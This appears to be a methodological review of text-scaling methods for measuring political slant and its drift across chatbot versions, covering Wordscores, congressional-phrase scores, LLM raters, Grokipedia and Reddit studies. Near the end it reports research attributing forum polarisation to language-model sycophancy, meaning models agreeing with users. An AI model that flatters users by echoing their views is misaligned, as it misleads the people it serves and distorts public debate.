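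Bruinsma and Gemenis consider this test too lenient because it used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the parties. Wordscores is supposed to estimate the distances between parties as well as their order. A method that placed four parties at 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have a perfect rank correlation with experts who placed them at 1, 2, 3 and 20.

Their own test was much harder. They scored the manifestos of 164 parties in 23 countries for the 2009 European Parliament election, using the parties' 2004 manifestos as reference texts. They ran 600 analyses to estimate positions on four dimensions, using three sources of reference positions and both ways of rescaling the scores.

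They first checked content validity, meaning whether the words that Wordscores counts relate to the dimension it is meant to measure. They looked up every scored word in the British manifestos to see whether its sentence concerned European integration. "Committee", for example, counted as relevant only when the sentence was about an EU committee. Most of the words appeared mainly in sentences about topics other than European integration.

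The UK Independence Party campaigned to take Britain out of the EU, and its manifesto clearly belonged at the anti-EU end of the scale. Wordscores gave it a raw score of 11.5, near the middle of a 20-point scale, with a confidence interval from 11.2 to 11.8. The original rescaling changed the score to 9.3 and widened the interval to between 5.5 and 13, so the party could have been on either side of the debate. The manifesto was very short, but Bruinsma and Gemenis point out that a lack of text should make an estimate less certain, not move it to the centre. They attribute the central score to the many words that had middling scores and nothing to do with Europe.

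For the comparison with experts, they used the concordance correlation, which is stricter than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

ρ(c) = 2 · ρ · σ(x) · σ(y) / [σ(x)² + σ(y)² + (μ(x) − μ(y))²]

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between two sets of positions, and σ and μ are their standard deviations and means. Suppose the experts' positions have a standard deviation of 2, and a method places every party exactly 3 points too far right. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the concordance is 8/17, or 0.47. If the method instead gets the mean right but halves every distance between parties, the ordinary correlation is again 1 and the concordance is 0.8. In a comparison of two chatbot versions, the first error would cancel out, but the second would halve the measured drift, and the ordinary correlation would not reveal this error.

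Bruinsma and Gemenis required only that Wordscores agree with other measures of party position as well as those measures agree with one another. It failed on every dimension with both rescalings, and the ordinary correlations were also very low. They also tested construct validity, which is whether a measure is related to other things in the way theory predicts. Wordscores positions predicted each party's political group in the European Parliament less well than the alternatives did.

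The software also introduced error, because two versions of the Wordscores program treat words missing from the reference texts differently. On the manifestos Bruinsma and Gemenis tested, the two versions' results correlated at 0.55 for left–right positions and 0.38 for social policy, although Kenneth Benoit, who wrote the program, had told them to expect about 0.97. Someone who updated the program between two measurements of a chatbot could therefore find drift even if the chatbot's answers had not changed.

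These results are a fair test of Wordscores as researchers often use it, but they probably don't show the best it can do. The manifestos came from a ready-made collection that included small pamphlets and passages about other parties' positions, and one Austrian document had only 119 words. Bruinsma and Gemenis suggest choosing documents more carefully, removing more of the common words and scoring only the passages about the relevant policy. These steps take time and knowledge of the language, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They would be easier with a chatbot, because the researcher can ask it for long answers about a single issue.

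Other tests also gave mixed results. Bruinsma and Gemenis describe a study of 13 West European countries by Bräuninger, Debus and Müller, in which Wordscores agreed well with the Comparative Manifesto Project in some countries but not others. Positions on single issues can be even harder to estimate. Ruedin and Morales (2017), in *Estimating Party Positions on Immigration*, compared manual and automated methods on 285 manifestos. They chose immigration partly because positions on it do not necessarily follow the left–right scale. Ruedin (2017), in *Why automated coding of party positions from manifestos may produce misleading conclusions*, warns that although automated methods save time on this issue, they can often mislead.

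### How much depends on the analyst's choices

Seven yes-or-no preprocessing choices, such as whether to drop rare words, would give 128 different tables of word counts from the same texts. Denny and Spirling (2018) report in *Text Preprocessing for Unsupervised Learning* that these choices have "profound effects on the results of real models for real data". They studied unsupervised methods, which work without labelled examples, as Wordfish does. They argue that political theory is usually too vague to determine which words to keep, and they provide software to test how far a finding depends on the choice.

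Widmer and colleagues, whose model learns from speeches by members of known parties, consider the exact preprocessing choices less critical for methods like theirs. There is good reason to expect this, because a model trained with party labels learns which differences in wording matter and will usually give a small weight to an irrelevant word that slips through. Without labels, the words left in the table determine what the scale measures.

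Parschan tested a wider range of choices, including the language model, the seed words and the number of topics. The experiment covered 17 scaling methods and six collections of text: manifestos, parliamentary speeches and political tweets from both Germany and the United States. Each run used one method with one combination of settings, and 4,565 of the 5,537 attempted runs succeeded.

To measure how much the settings mattered, Parschan used an intraclass correlation, or ICC. The calculation first adjusts each party's score for its context, such as the party, the country and the type of text. It then divides the remaining variation into two parts:

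score = context + u(i) + error

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The term u(i) is a shift that combination of settings i gives to every party alike. τ² is the variance of these shared shifts, and σ² is the variance of everything left over. An invented example with three combinations of settings shows what the ICC counts:

| Settings | Left party | Centre party | Right party |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 1 |
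| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Every party moves one point to the right between A and B. This shared shift accounts for the whole difference, so the ICC is 1. Between A and C, the left and right parties trade places but the average stays at 0, so there is no shared shift and the ICC is 0.

Thirteen of the 17 methods had an ICC below 0.10, but Parschan warns against taking a low ICC as evidence that the ordering of parties is stable or that the method is valid. The ICC rises when settings push all parties in the same direction, which few settings do. Wordfish can hardly produce such a shift, because it sets the mean position to 0 in every run. When settings rearrange the parties, the changes go into σ² and lower the ICC, so the ICC can be low even when the ordering is chaotic. A method that put the parties in the same wrong order every time would also have an ICC of 0.

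To measure how often the scale changed direction, Parschan checked whether each run put the German Greens to the left of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), and the Democrats to the left of the Republicans. For the seven methods whose ICC was essentially zero, between 19 and 53 percent of runs had the order backwards. The table covers three of these methods and five others, leaving out runs whose direction was unclear.

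| Method | ICC | Runs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Wordfish | 0.00 | 19% |
| Wordscores | 0.00 | 24% |
| Wordshoal | 0.00 | 52% |
| Several LLM raters with defined scales (Benoit and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0% |
| Asking an LLM rater and averaging | 0.09 | 7% |
| Latent semantic scaling | 0.19 | 51% |
| Semantic scaling | 0.28 | 49% |
| Text-based ideal points | 0.34 | 54% |

If an unanchored method's direction is arbitrary, about half of its runs would be expected to come out reversed, and a researcher can correct this by flipping the scale. The 24 percent reversal rate for Wordscores is more worrying, because its reference texts are supposed to fix the direction. Its ICC is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.74, because a small share of its settings produced extremely unstable scores. Flipping the reversed runs left the ICCs of all seven methods at or close to zero, so the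 reversals had not been hiding a shared shift.

Pairwise comparison with guided questions had the highest ICC, 0.81, but this figure came from only four combinations of settings and fell to 0.36 after Parschan aligned the directions.

The ICC captures sensitivity to shifts in scores, which matters least for measuring drift because a shift shared by both versions of a chatbot cancels out when they are compared. A reversed scale is more serious because it makes a move to the left look like a move to the right. Scales rarely reversed when LLM raters scored texts from written instructions, but with semantic scaling, the choice of language model could move the AfD from one end of the scale to the other.

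The language model, the seed words and the number of topics accounted for most of the shared shifts that settings produced. The thresholds for dropping rare words had no measurable influence. This need not contradict Denny and Spirling, because preprocessing involves many other decisions and the ICC leaves out most kinds of change. But in the German manifestos, Wordfish also placed the parties almost identically whichever thresholds Parschan used, so these settings do seem harmless there.

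Latent semantic scaling can give very different party positions depending on the seed words. Parschan applied the method to German manifestos from 2021 and 2025 with five seed lists. A list containing little more than the German words for "left" and "right" placed the AfD on the far right and the Social Democrats on the far left. A list derived from a statistical comparison of partisan vocabulary placed the AfD on the far left. Another, derived from Wordfish, placed it on the far right, and the last two clustered nearly all the parties towards the centre. The manifestos were the same each time, but the choice of list also affected whether the software generated extra seeds automatically.

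Parschan notes that sensitivity to seed words can be desirable, since researchers use them to specify what the method measures. The AfD's position is so well known that anyone would notice the error, but nobody knows in advance whether a chatbot's new version is to the left or right of its old one, so a bad seed list could easily go unnoticed. A researcher can guard against this by first checking that the list puts some familiar parties in the right order.

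### From Congress to television and newspapers

Researchers usually build scales for American politics from speeches in Congress, where every speaker's party and votes are on record. Scoring a chatbot's output with such a scale requires transfer, which means applying a scale learned on one kind of text to another. News is a useful first test of transfer because people can rate its political slant.

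In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) built a model from speeches given in Congress in 2015 and 2016. They selected the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases among those that also appeared at least 20 times in their television transcripts. They trained the model to use the frequency of each phrase in a legislator's speeches to predict that legislator's position, as estimated from votes. For legislators not included in its training data, the model's predictions correlated at 0.849 with those estimates.

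Next, they applied the model to 250 segments of television news. Each segment had about 800 words, or five minutes of airtime, and three trained research assistants had rated it from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The correlation between the model's scores and these ratings was only 0.225. For segments from an earlier study, which people had labelled liberal, neutral or conservative, the correlation was 0.119.

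A second method based on word choice did much better. Dutta and colleagues adapted the measure Gentzkow and colleagues had used for Congress, which captures how easily an observer could guess a speaker's party from a phrase. They compared the words in each segment from the cable channels Fox News, MSNBC and CNN with those of the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC. On the 224 cable segments in the sample, the results correlated with the ratings at 0.819.

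This method also relies on wording, so the congressional model cannot have failed only because it counts words. The television method may work better because it compares television with television instead of comparing across two genres. It can also use the broadcast networks as a baseline because they are close to neutral, but there is no obvious equivalent baseline for chatbots.

GPT-4o scored each segment from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.92 on the full sample and 0.928 on the cable segments. It agreed with the assistants about as well as they agreed with one another. It did no worse on segments broadcast after its training data ended, which is evidence that its scores did not merely reflect what others had written about those programmes in its training data.

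The sampling method inflates these figures somewhat. Dutta and colleagues chose segments from across the range of GPT-4o's own scores, so strongly partisan segments were much more common than they are on television. A wider spread tends to raise correlations, and it probably raised GPT-4o's the most because its scores were used to choose the segments. On the segments from the earlier study, GPT-4o's correlation was lower, at 0.796, perhaps partly because those labels had only three categories. It was still far above the congressional model's 0.119.

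Congressional phrases have done better on written news. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper index had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings. Rozado tested a similar measure on a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. It had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, an organisation that classifies outlets in five categories from left to right. Rozado identified 2,000 partisan phrases in congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022, half of them Democratic and half Republican. He dropped phrases that were rare in The New York Times, which removed much of the jargon peculiar to Congress. He then measured whether each outlet's use of the phrases each year was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'.

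| Method | Texts | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional phrases (Dutta and colleagues) | Speeches by legislators new to the model | Positions based on votes | 0.849 |
| Congressional phrases (Dutta and colleagues) | 250 television segments | Trained assistants' ratings | 0.225 |
| Word choice against broadcast news | 224 cable segments | Trained assistants' ratings | 0.819 |
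| GPT-4o | 250 television segments | Trained assistants' ratings | 0.92 |
| Congressional phrases (Gentzkow and Shapiro) | Newspapers | Readers' ratings | 0.40 |
| Congressional phrases (Rozado) | Outlets in single years | AllSides ratings | 0.80 |

### How the amount of text changes the correlation

The amount of text behind each score varies widely, so these figures alone don't establish that congressional phrases work for news articles but fail for television. The 0.849 is for legislators, whose scores could draw on two years of speeches, while the 0.225 is for five minutes of television. According to Dutta and colleagues, the newspapers behind the 0.40 each contained at least 25,000 mentions of the partisan phrases. Rozado's units averaged about 3,000 articles or more.

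Short texts contain few partisan phrases, so chance has a large effect on their scores. Widmer and colleagues found that 17 percent of cable news transcripts scored exactly zero on their congressional scale, compared with less than 1 percent of the speeches on which they had built it. Averaging many texts reduces the effect of chance. If r is the correlation for a single text, the correlation for the average of n texts is

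r(n) = r / √[r² + (1 − r²) / n]

The formula assumes that all n texts from a source share the same true position, that the ratings measure it exactly, and that the errors in the texts' scores are independent. Under these assumptions, a correlation of 0.225 for single segments would rise to 0.59 for averages of 10 segments, 0.80 for 33 and 0.92 for 100. A method that is nearly useless for one segment could therefore, in principle, match Rozado's result when its scores are averaged over less than three hours of television.

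Real data show the same effect. Dutta and colleagues trained a smaller neural network to imitate GPT-4o's scores. Its correlation with those scores rose from 0.896 for single segments to 0.976 for whole episodes, which contained about nine segments each.

*Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (Ncib, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 13,304 sentences from British manifestos as left-wing, neutral or right-wing on economic policy. Its agreement with experts on single sentences was mediocre, with F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.68. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Yet positions based on all the labels in a manifesto correlated at 0.97 with the experts' positions.

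A scale built from congressional speeches can be unreliable on single texts, even those same speeches. The model of Widmer and colleagues classified 71 percent of Republican speeches as right-wing, but also 42 percent of Democratic ones. It classified 48 percent of Fox News transcripts and 34 percent of MSNBC transcripts as right-wing. With 25 transcripts from each channel, that gap would be about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 from each, it would be more than six standard errors. Researchers comparing chatbot versions should therefore draw conclusions from large sets of answers, even if the software scores each answer separately.

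But averaging removes only random errors. If a scale scores any discussion of race as left-wing, it will repeat that error in every article that discusses race. This may partly explain why the newspaper correlation was only 0.40 despite the amount of text. The readers' ratings were also noisy, and local dailies may differ less from one another than outlets that range from left to right on AllSides.

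Ncib gives better evidence that genre itself affects performance, because the model classified single sentences in both genres. Ncib fine-tuned a model called POLITICS on 1,000 manifesto sentences. On sentences from other parts of the manifestos, its F1 scores were 0.66 for left-wing, 0.57 for neutral and 0.49 for right-wing sentences. On 900 sentences from House of Commons speeches, the scores fell to 0.51, 0.49 and 0.26. Part of the drop may have come from the labels, since experts had coded the manifestos, while Ncib alone coded the speeches.

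Dutta and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.849 to 0.225 to the difference between congressional and television language. That is probably part of the explanation, but they also changed the amount of text and the standard of comparison. Scoring 800-word pieces of congressional speech with the same model would show how much of the fall is due to length.

### Telling authors apart and tracking one author

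Nearly all these correlations compare different authors or outlets, whereas drift is a change in a single source over time. Rozado's check included several years for most outlets but compared each year's score with a rating of the outlet as a whole. The 0.80 correlation therefore shows that congressional phrases can distinguish a left-wing outlet from a right-wing one, but not that they could detect one outlet moving to the right between 2017 and 2023.

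Small differences are harder to detect because the errors stay the same size while the differences shrink. If true positions have a standard deviation of s and the errors have one of e, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

If a method has errors of 10 points on a 100-point scale, its estimates would have a correlation of 0.93 with the true positions of sources whose spread is 25 points. The correlation would be only 0.45 for versions of one chatbot whose spread is 5 points.

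British manifestos are one of the closest parallels to successive chatbot versions, because the same party wrote a new one for each election. Ncib's data cover three parties at six elections from 1987 to 2010. GPT-4o's overall correlation of 0.97 with the experts depended largely on the differences between parties. Within individual parties, the correlation was 0.98 for Labour, 0.63 for the Liberal Democrats and 0.09 for the Conservatives. Gemini 1.5 Flash's correlation was 0.82 for the Conservatives but −0.21 for the Liberal Democrats.

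Six manifestos are too few for a precise correlation, and the experts' scores are open to dispute. When Ncib used crowd workers' ratings as the standard instead, GPT-4o's correlation for the Conservatives rose from 0.09 to 0.84. It isn't clear which group was right about how the party had moved. But the problem didn't show in the overall figure, so a study of drift should report how well its method tracks changes in each author's position.

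The evidence on whether Wordscores can track change is also disputed. Bruinsma and Gemenis report that Ian Budge and Paul Pennings applied it to British parties over time and found almost no change where the Comparative Manifesto Project showed movement. Benoit and Laver replied that Budge and Pennings had misapplied the method by merging several manifestos into each reference text, and that the project's estimates were a questionable standard. Researchers can often agree on which of two parties is further left, but they have no similarly secure record of how far a party has moved.

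A good result on human-written text is still a reason to prefer one method over another. LLM raters have the strongest record on these tests, and a method that places UKIP in the middle on Europe should not be the only evidence about a chatbot. A method that separates parties or news channels well may be good enough to compare two chatbots that differ as much as those do. To compare successive versions of one chatbot, it needs further testing on that chatbot's own answers, because an update can change the style of almost every answer. Stylistic habits partly cancel out across many human authors, but they do not cancel out in that case.

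## Slant scores applied to AI-written text

Researchers can run a slant score on AI-written text as easily as on a newspaper. The most direct attempt is Rozado's study of 28 language models, published in January 2025 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Other researchers have since scored an AI-written encyclopedia and a political forum whose users may have begun to write with ChatGPT.

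### Congressional phrases in chatbot answers

Rozado scored both the models and the news outlets with the same congressional phrases, 1,000 from each party. To pass the newspaper filter, a phrase had to be among the 200,000 most frequent in a sample of New York Times articles but not among the top 100, which often named cities. "Gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights" are typical Democratic phrases, and "southern border", "job creators" and "government spending" are typical Republican ones.

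Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, such as immigration, housing and energy. It also wrote 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, judges and journalists. One policy prompt asked how the United States could refine its policies on a topic, and one prompt about people asked for the most important facts about a person. Each model therefore produced 810 texts on policy and 4,350 on people, so about 84 percent were closer to biography than to political argument.

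Twenty of the models were chatbots. Six were base models, which are trained to continue a text but not yet to follow instructions. The other two, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, were experimental models with extra training on politically slanted text.

To compare a model with the two parties, Rozado used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of frequencies differ:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(j) · log₂[P(j) / M(j)] + ½ Σ Q(j) · log₂[Q(j) / M(j)]

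P(j) is phrase j's share of all the partisan phrases in the model's texts, Q(j) is its share in one party's speeches, and M(j) is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sets have no phrase in common. The model's slant is the difference between two divergences:

slant = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

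A negative score means that the model's phrases are closer to the Democrats'.

Like the earlier phrase methods, this one responds to topic mix. If the neutral word "policy" is dropped from the Wordscores example, "inequality" and "border" make up 80 and 20 percent of the left reference text, 20 and 80 percent of the right one, 50 and 50 percent of version A, and 25 and 75 percent of version B. Under this method, version A scores 0, version B scores 0.23, and the right reference would score 0.28. Version B is more than four fifths of the way from the centre to the right reference, although both versions take the same stance on every issue.

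A short text can also score closer to zero than a long one with the same partisan mix. Suppose each party takes 80 percent of its partisan phrases from its own list and 20 percent from the other party's, and uses all the phrases on a list equally often. A chatbot that takes three quarters of its phrases from the Democratic list will score about −0.23 with a very large amount of text. If its answers contain only 100 partisan phrases, all different, it will score about −0.07, because most of the 2,000 phrases are missing and its phrase frequencies are unlike either party's.

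This was probably a smaller problem for Rozado, who had thousands of texts from each model, and some real phrases are much more common than others. But a researcher who scored a few hundred answers from each version of a chatbot could conclude that it had become more partisan when its answers had only become longer.

All 20 chatbots scored closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The base models did too, but by much less. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, while RightwingGPT leaned only slightly towards the Republicans.

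The newest chatbots in the study were from the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. Companies have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. The results for the two slanted models are less dated, because they show how the method scores text meant to lean one way.

### Why RightwingGPT scored so close to the middle

Rozado offers two explanations. LeftwingGPT may be the more extreme of the two models, or Republicans in Congress may use less common language than Democrats do. "Health insurance" and "domestic violence" probably come up in everyday language more often than "balanced budget" and "fiscal year". Rozado calls the second explanation speculative because it is hard to establish what counts as everyday language.

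If the second explanation is right, zero on the scale is not neutral for AI-written text. Suppose unslanted text scores −3 on some scale, and slanted training moves a model by 4 points in either direction. The left-wing model will score −7 and the right-wing one +1, the kind of pattern Rozado found. The base models' mildly Democratic scores are consistent with this explanation, but they could also arise because their training text leans left, which Rozado considers possible.

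The prompts may have contributed to the scores. "Voting rights" was both a policy topic in the prompts and a phrase counted as Democratic, so repeating the question moved a model's score towards the Democrats. Other topics, such as Second Amendment rights, may have had the opposite effect.

Conservative writers may also use fewer of the Republican phrases than the length of the list suggests. A text in favour of lower taxes might well mention "tax increases" but has little reason to mention the Marine Corps, which is also on the list. The newspaper filter removes any Republican slogan that The New York Times rarely prints. Still, when Rozado scored news outlets, the right-leaning ones tended to use the Republican phrases, so the scale can detect conservative prose.

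Comparing two versions of a chatbot cancels any constant offset in their slant scores, but it doesn't correct for a score that is more sensitive to moves in one direction than the other. If a chatbot can become much more conservative without using many more phrases from the Republican list, a move to the right will look smaller than an equal move to the left.

### Three other measures of the same models

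Rozado also measured the models' politics in three other ways. GPT-4o-mini labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It also labelled each text about a public figure as negative, neutral or positive towards that person. Finally, each model took each of three political questionnaires ten times. These questionnaires force a model to choose from preset answers, which few users ask it to do.

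| Measure | Chatbots | Base models | Slanted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional phrases | Closer to Democrats | Same direction, much weaker | As intended, but RightwingGPT only slightly |
| Policy recommendations | Mostly left-leaning | Mostly left-leaning, usually weaker | Mostly as intended |
| Sentiment towards public figures | More positive towards the left | Same direction, much weaker | As intended |
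| Questionnaires | Left of centre on average | Near the centre | As intended |

When Rozado combined the four measures, the two slanted models scored closest to the extremes. The other measures must therefore have placed RightwingGPT well to the right, which suggests that the phrase-based measure understated its slant.

The agreement among the measures is weaker evidence than four separate studies would be, because three of them use the same texts and two use labels from the same LLM rater. The sentiment labels may also reflect facts instead of the model's attitude, since an accurate account of a politician's criminal conviction tends to sound negative. The questionnaire results for base models differ from those of the other measures, perhaps because base models often answer incoherently and random answers average out near the centre.

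Rozado converted each measure to z-scores, averaged them and ranked the 20 chatbots from least to most biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo came 10th, GPT-4 Turbo 15th and GPT-4o 17th. Ranks do not show how far apart the models are, and z-scores depend on which other models are in the study, so these results do not by themselves establish a steady leftward drift in OpenAI's models. Rozado also warns that a different mix of measures might produce a different ranking.

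### Describing a position or holding it

An accurate description of a conservative politician's views will contain conservative phrases, no matter who writes it. Since most of Rozado's texts were about public figures, some of the partisan language in them probably reflected the views of the people the models were describing.

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model Grok. Grokipedia makes this problem easier to study because its articles can be paired with Wikipedia's articles on the same people. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,162 American politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November.

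The study used Political DEBATE, a classifier based on textual entailment, like the models in semantic scaling. For each sentence in a biography, it estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. The biography's lean is the average conservative probability minus the average liberal probability.

One pair of sentences reports that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 that bans abortion once a heartbeat is detectable. The classifier gives Wikipedia's sentence a 0.000005 probability of coming from a supporter of conservatives. Grokipedia's sentence, which begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", gets 0.9999996. "Pro-life" is the label that opponents of abortion prefer, so the sentence is arguably slanted. But it states DeWine's position, not the author's, and doesn't justify near certainty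 about the author's politics.

In February, 89 percent of Republicans had a biography that leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, and the average difference was 0.126. For Democrats the average difference was only 0.001, because Grokipedia's biographies had higher probabilities of support for both conservatives (by 0.044) and liberals (by 0.043), and these increases nearly cancelled out. The same could happen between two versions of a chatbot, so a researcher should report both average probabilities as well as the difference between them. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten some of its articles in March, but the results for the same politicians in November were almost identical.

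For 1,022 of the politicians, Koch and Posztos could compare the lean with DW-NOMINATE, a left–right score based on votes in Congress. The lean rose with this score at a slope of 0.437 in Grokipedia and 0.210 in Wikipedia. The difference between the encyclopedias was approximately

Grokipedia − Wikipedia = 0.067 + 0.227 · ideology

A conservative at +0.5 would have a biography 0.18 further right in Grokipedia. A liberal at −0.3 would have a biography with almost the same score, and one at −0.6 would have a biography 0.07 further left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party. They suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters.

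However, they acknowledge that the classifier "cannot tell taking sides from describing positions". As an invented example, suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.6 to every sentence that describes a conservative view and 0 to every other sentence. If 10 percent of the sentences in a conservative's Wikipedia biography describe the person's views, the biography's lean is 0.06. If 20 percent do in the Grokipedia biography, its lean is 0.12. If biographies of liberals showed the same pattern in the opposite direction, Grokipedia's slope would be twice Wikipedia's, although neither encyclopedia took sides.

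The real ratio stayed close to 2 among the articles most similar in length. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because articles of equal length can still differ in their share of sentences about politics. Extra description alone would explain the offset of 0.067 to the right only if the classifier reacts more strongly to conservative views than to liberal ones.

Koch and Posztos also counted congressional phrases. Typical Republican phrases appeared more often in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, with no detectable difference for Democrats. This agrees with the classifier, but an article that says more about a Republican's positions will contain more Republican phrases, so the check has the same weakness.

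An LLM rater can at least be told to separate description from support. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave four models the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The prompt adapted Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which includes distinguishing facts from opinions and avoiding judgemental language. The models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour.

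In a study by Vlahos and colleagues, 39 percent of the AI models' ratings of Grokipedia and 29.7 percent of their ratings of Wikipedia indicated some bias. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as further from neutral on average. The definition of neutrality in the prompt does not seem to have determined the result. When Vlahos and colleagues removed it for 100 pairs of articles, about 94 percent of the ratings kept the same direction.

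They then related the ratings to experts' scores for the politicians' parties. For a politician from a party with average scores, Grokipedia's article was 0.165 points more favourable than Wikipedia's. Each standard deviation to the right on economic policy added 0.226 points to that difference. On these figures, Wikipedia's article is more favourable only for politicians whose parties are more than about 0.7 standard deviations to the left of the average on economic policy.

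This result seems to conflict with the idea that Grokipedia writes in the voice of each politician's supporters, which should produce favourable articles about the left as well. The samples differ, since Koch and Posztos studied only Americans. But both findings could also hold if Grokipedia described left-wing politicians' views at length without endorsing them. The classifier could count the description as support for liberals, while LLM raters following the definition of neutrality would not.

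The LLM raters are an uncertain standard, however. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 25 percent of the articles as neutral, compared with 87 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and all four models gave the same rating to only 24 percent of the articles. Their disagreements were rarely large, but Vlahos and colleagues have not yet compared the models' ratings with those of human readers.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, tried another way of separating what an article reports from how it presents its subject, by extracting who supports or opposes whom. If an article says that Senator Mark Kelly credited Donald Trump with a peace deal, they attribute the support to Kelly, not to the encyclopedia. These relationships were largely the same in both encyclopedias.

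Hadad and colleagues then used a language model to identify praise in the opening section of each article. For several American political figures, including Trump and Marco Rubio, a larger share of Grokipedia's sentences contained praise. This is some evidence that Grokipedia changed how it describes its subjects as well as how much it describes them.

However, that study used Grokipedia's first version. The articles that Vlahos and colleagues collected averaged about 15,500 words in that version and 6,500 in the next, so the earlier findings may no longer hold.

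### Reddit comments before and after ChatGPT

Slant scores can also show apparent drift in text that people write with AI help. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, scored 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They based the scores on phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record, with a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative).

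Wang and colleagues classified forum authors as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their average score from June to November 2021. They compared the three months before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. By this calculation, liberal-leaning authors moved left by 0.0030 and conservative-leaning authors moved right by 0.0026. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT increased ideological polarisation on the forum.

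There is little evidence that the score measures ideology in comments this short. The comments average 34 words, and at least half of them score exactly 0. Wang and colleagues compared the score with seven other political classifiers and describe the correlations as positive but modest. Their R² values correspond to correlations of about 0.001 to 0.03, which are statistically significant only because there are millions of comments.

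The other classifiers may also work badly on Reddit, which could explain the low correlations. But congressional phrases also matched human ratings poorly when Dutta and colleagues applied them to television segments more than twenty times as long.

The estimated effect also looks different when the changes in each year appear separately:

| Change in score after 30 November | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | Difference |
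|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Slant scores hardly moved after ChatGPT appeared. Almost all of the effect comes from the previous year, when liberal-leaning authors moved right and conservative-leaning authors moved left. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a deviation from the earlier year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence.

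Regression to the mean could explain that pattern. The months used to classify the authors include the "before" months of the comparison year. Some authors probably counted as liberal-leaning because they happened to use a few Democratic phrases in those months, and their later comments returned to normal. The group's comments did score 0.004 to 0.005 further left in autumn 2021 than in autumn 2020 or autumn 2022.

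Someone testing a chatbot could make the same mistake. If a researcher picked the questions on which a chatbot's answers scored furthest left and asked them again, the new answers would tend to score further right even if the chatbot had not changed.

A change in style could also move scores like these. ChatGPT tends to write longer and more formal text than Reddit users do. If the method adds up the weights of the phrases in each comment, doubling the length of every comment will roughly double a group's average slant. Dividing by length would prevent this, but not the effect of formality. When polishing a user's comment, ChatGPT might replace "Obamacare" with "Affordable Care Act", which is one of the Democratic phrases.

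Length is unlikely to explain the result here. Less active authors, whose scores changed most, wrote comments that grew by about three words relative to the previous year's change. But this effect also comes from the previous year, and in 2022–23 the length of their comments changed by less than a fifth of a word.

A single score can mean little. One comment that openly quotes ChatGPT discusses how Republicans might choose a Speaker of the House and takes no position on policy. It still scores 0.053 towards the conservative end, about 18 times the reported effect.

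Wang and colleagues attribute the polarisation to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. They used a detector to identify replies that a language model had probably helped to write, and found that these replies had slant scores closer to those of the posts they answered than other replies did. Agreement would produce this pattern, but so would restating the other person's argument before responding to it. A reply that repeats the phrase "gun violence" from the original post will score as more Democratic on this scale, even if it opposes gun control.

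## Reader ratings, stance coding and questionnaires as checks

Readers can tell when a reply opposes gun control, so their judgement is an obvious check on a slant score. Researchers can also code each text's stance on a named issue, or have the model fill in a questionnaire or vote on bills. These checks measure different things, so a slant score can agree with one and disagree with another.

### What readers perceive

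Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked Americans to judge chatbots' answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 political topics. The raters compared answers in pairs without knowing which model had written each one.

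Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a milder one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Respondents' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

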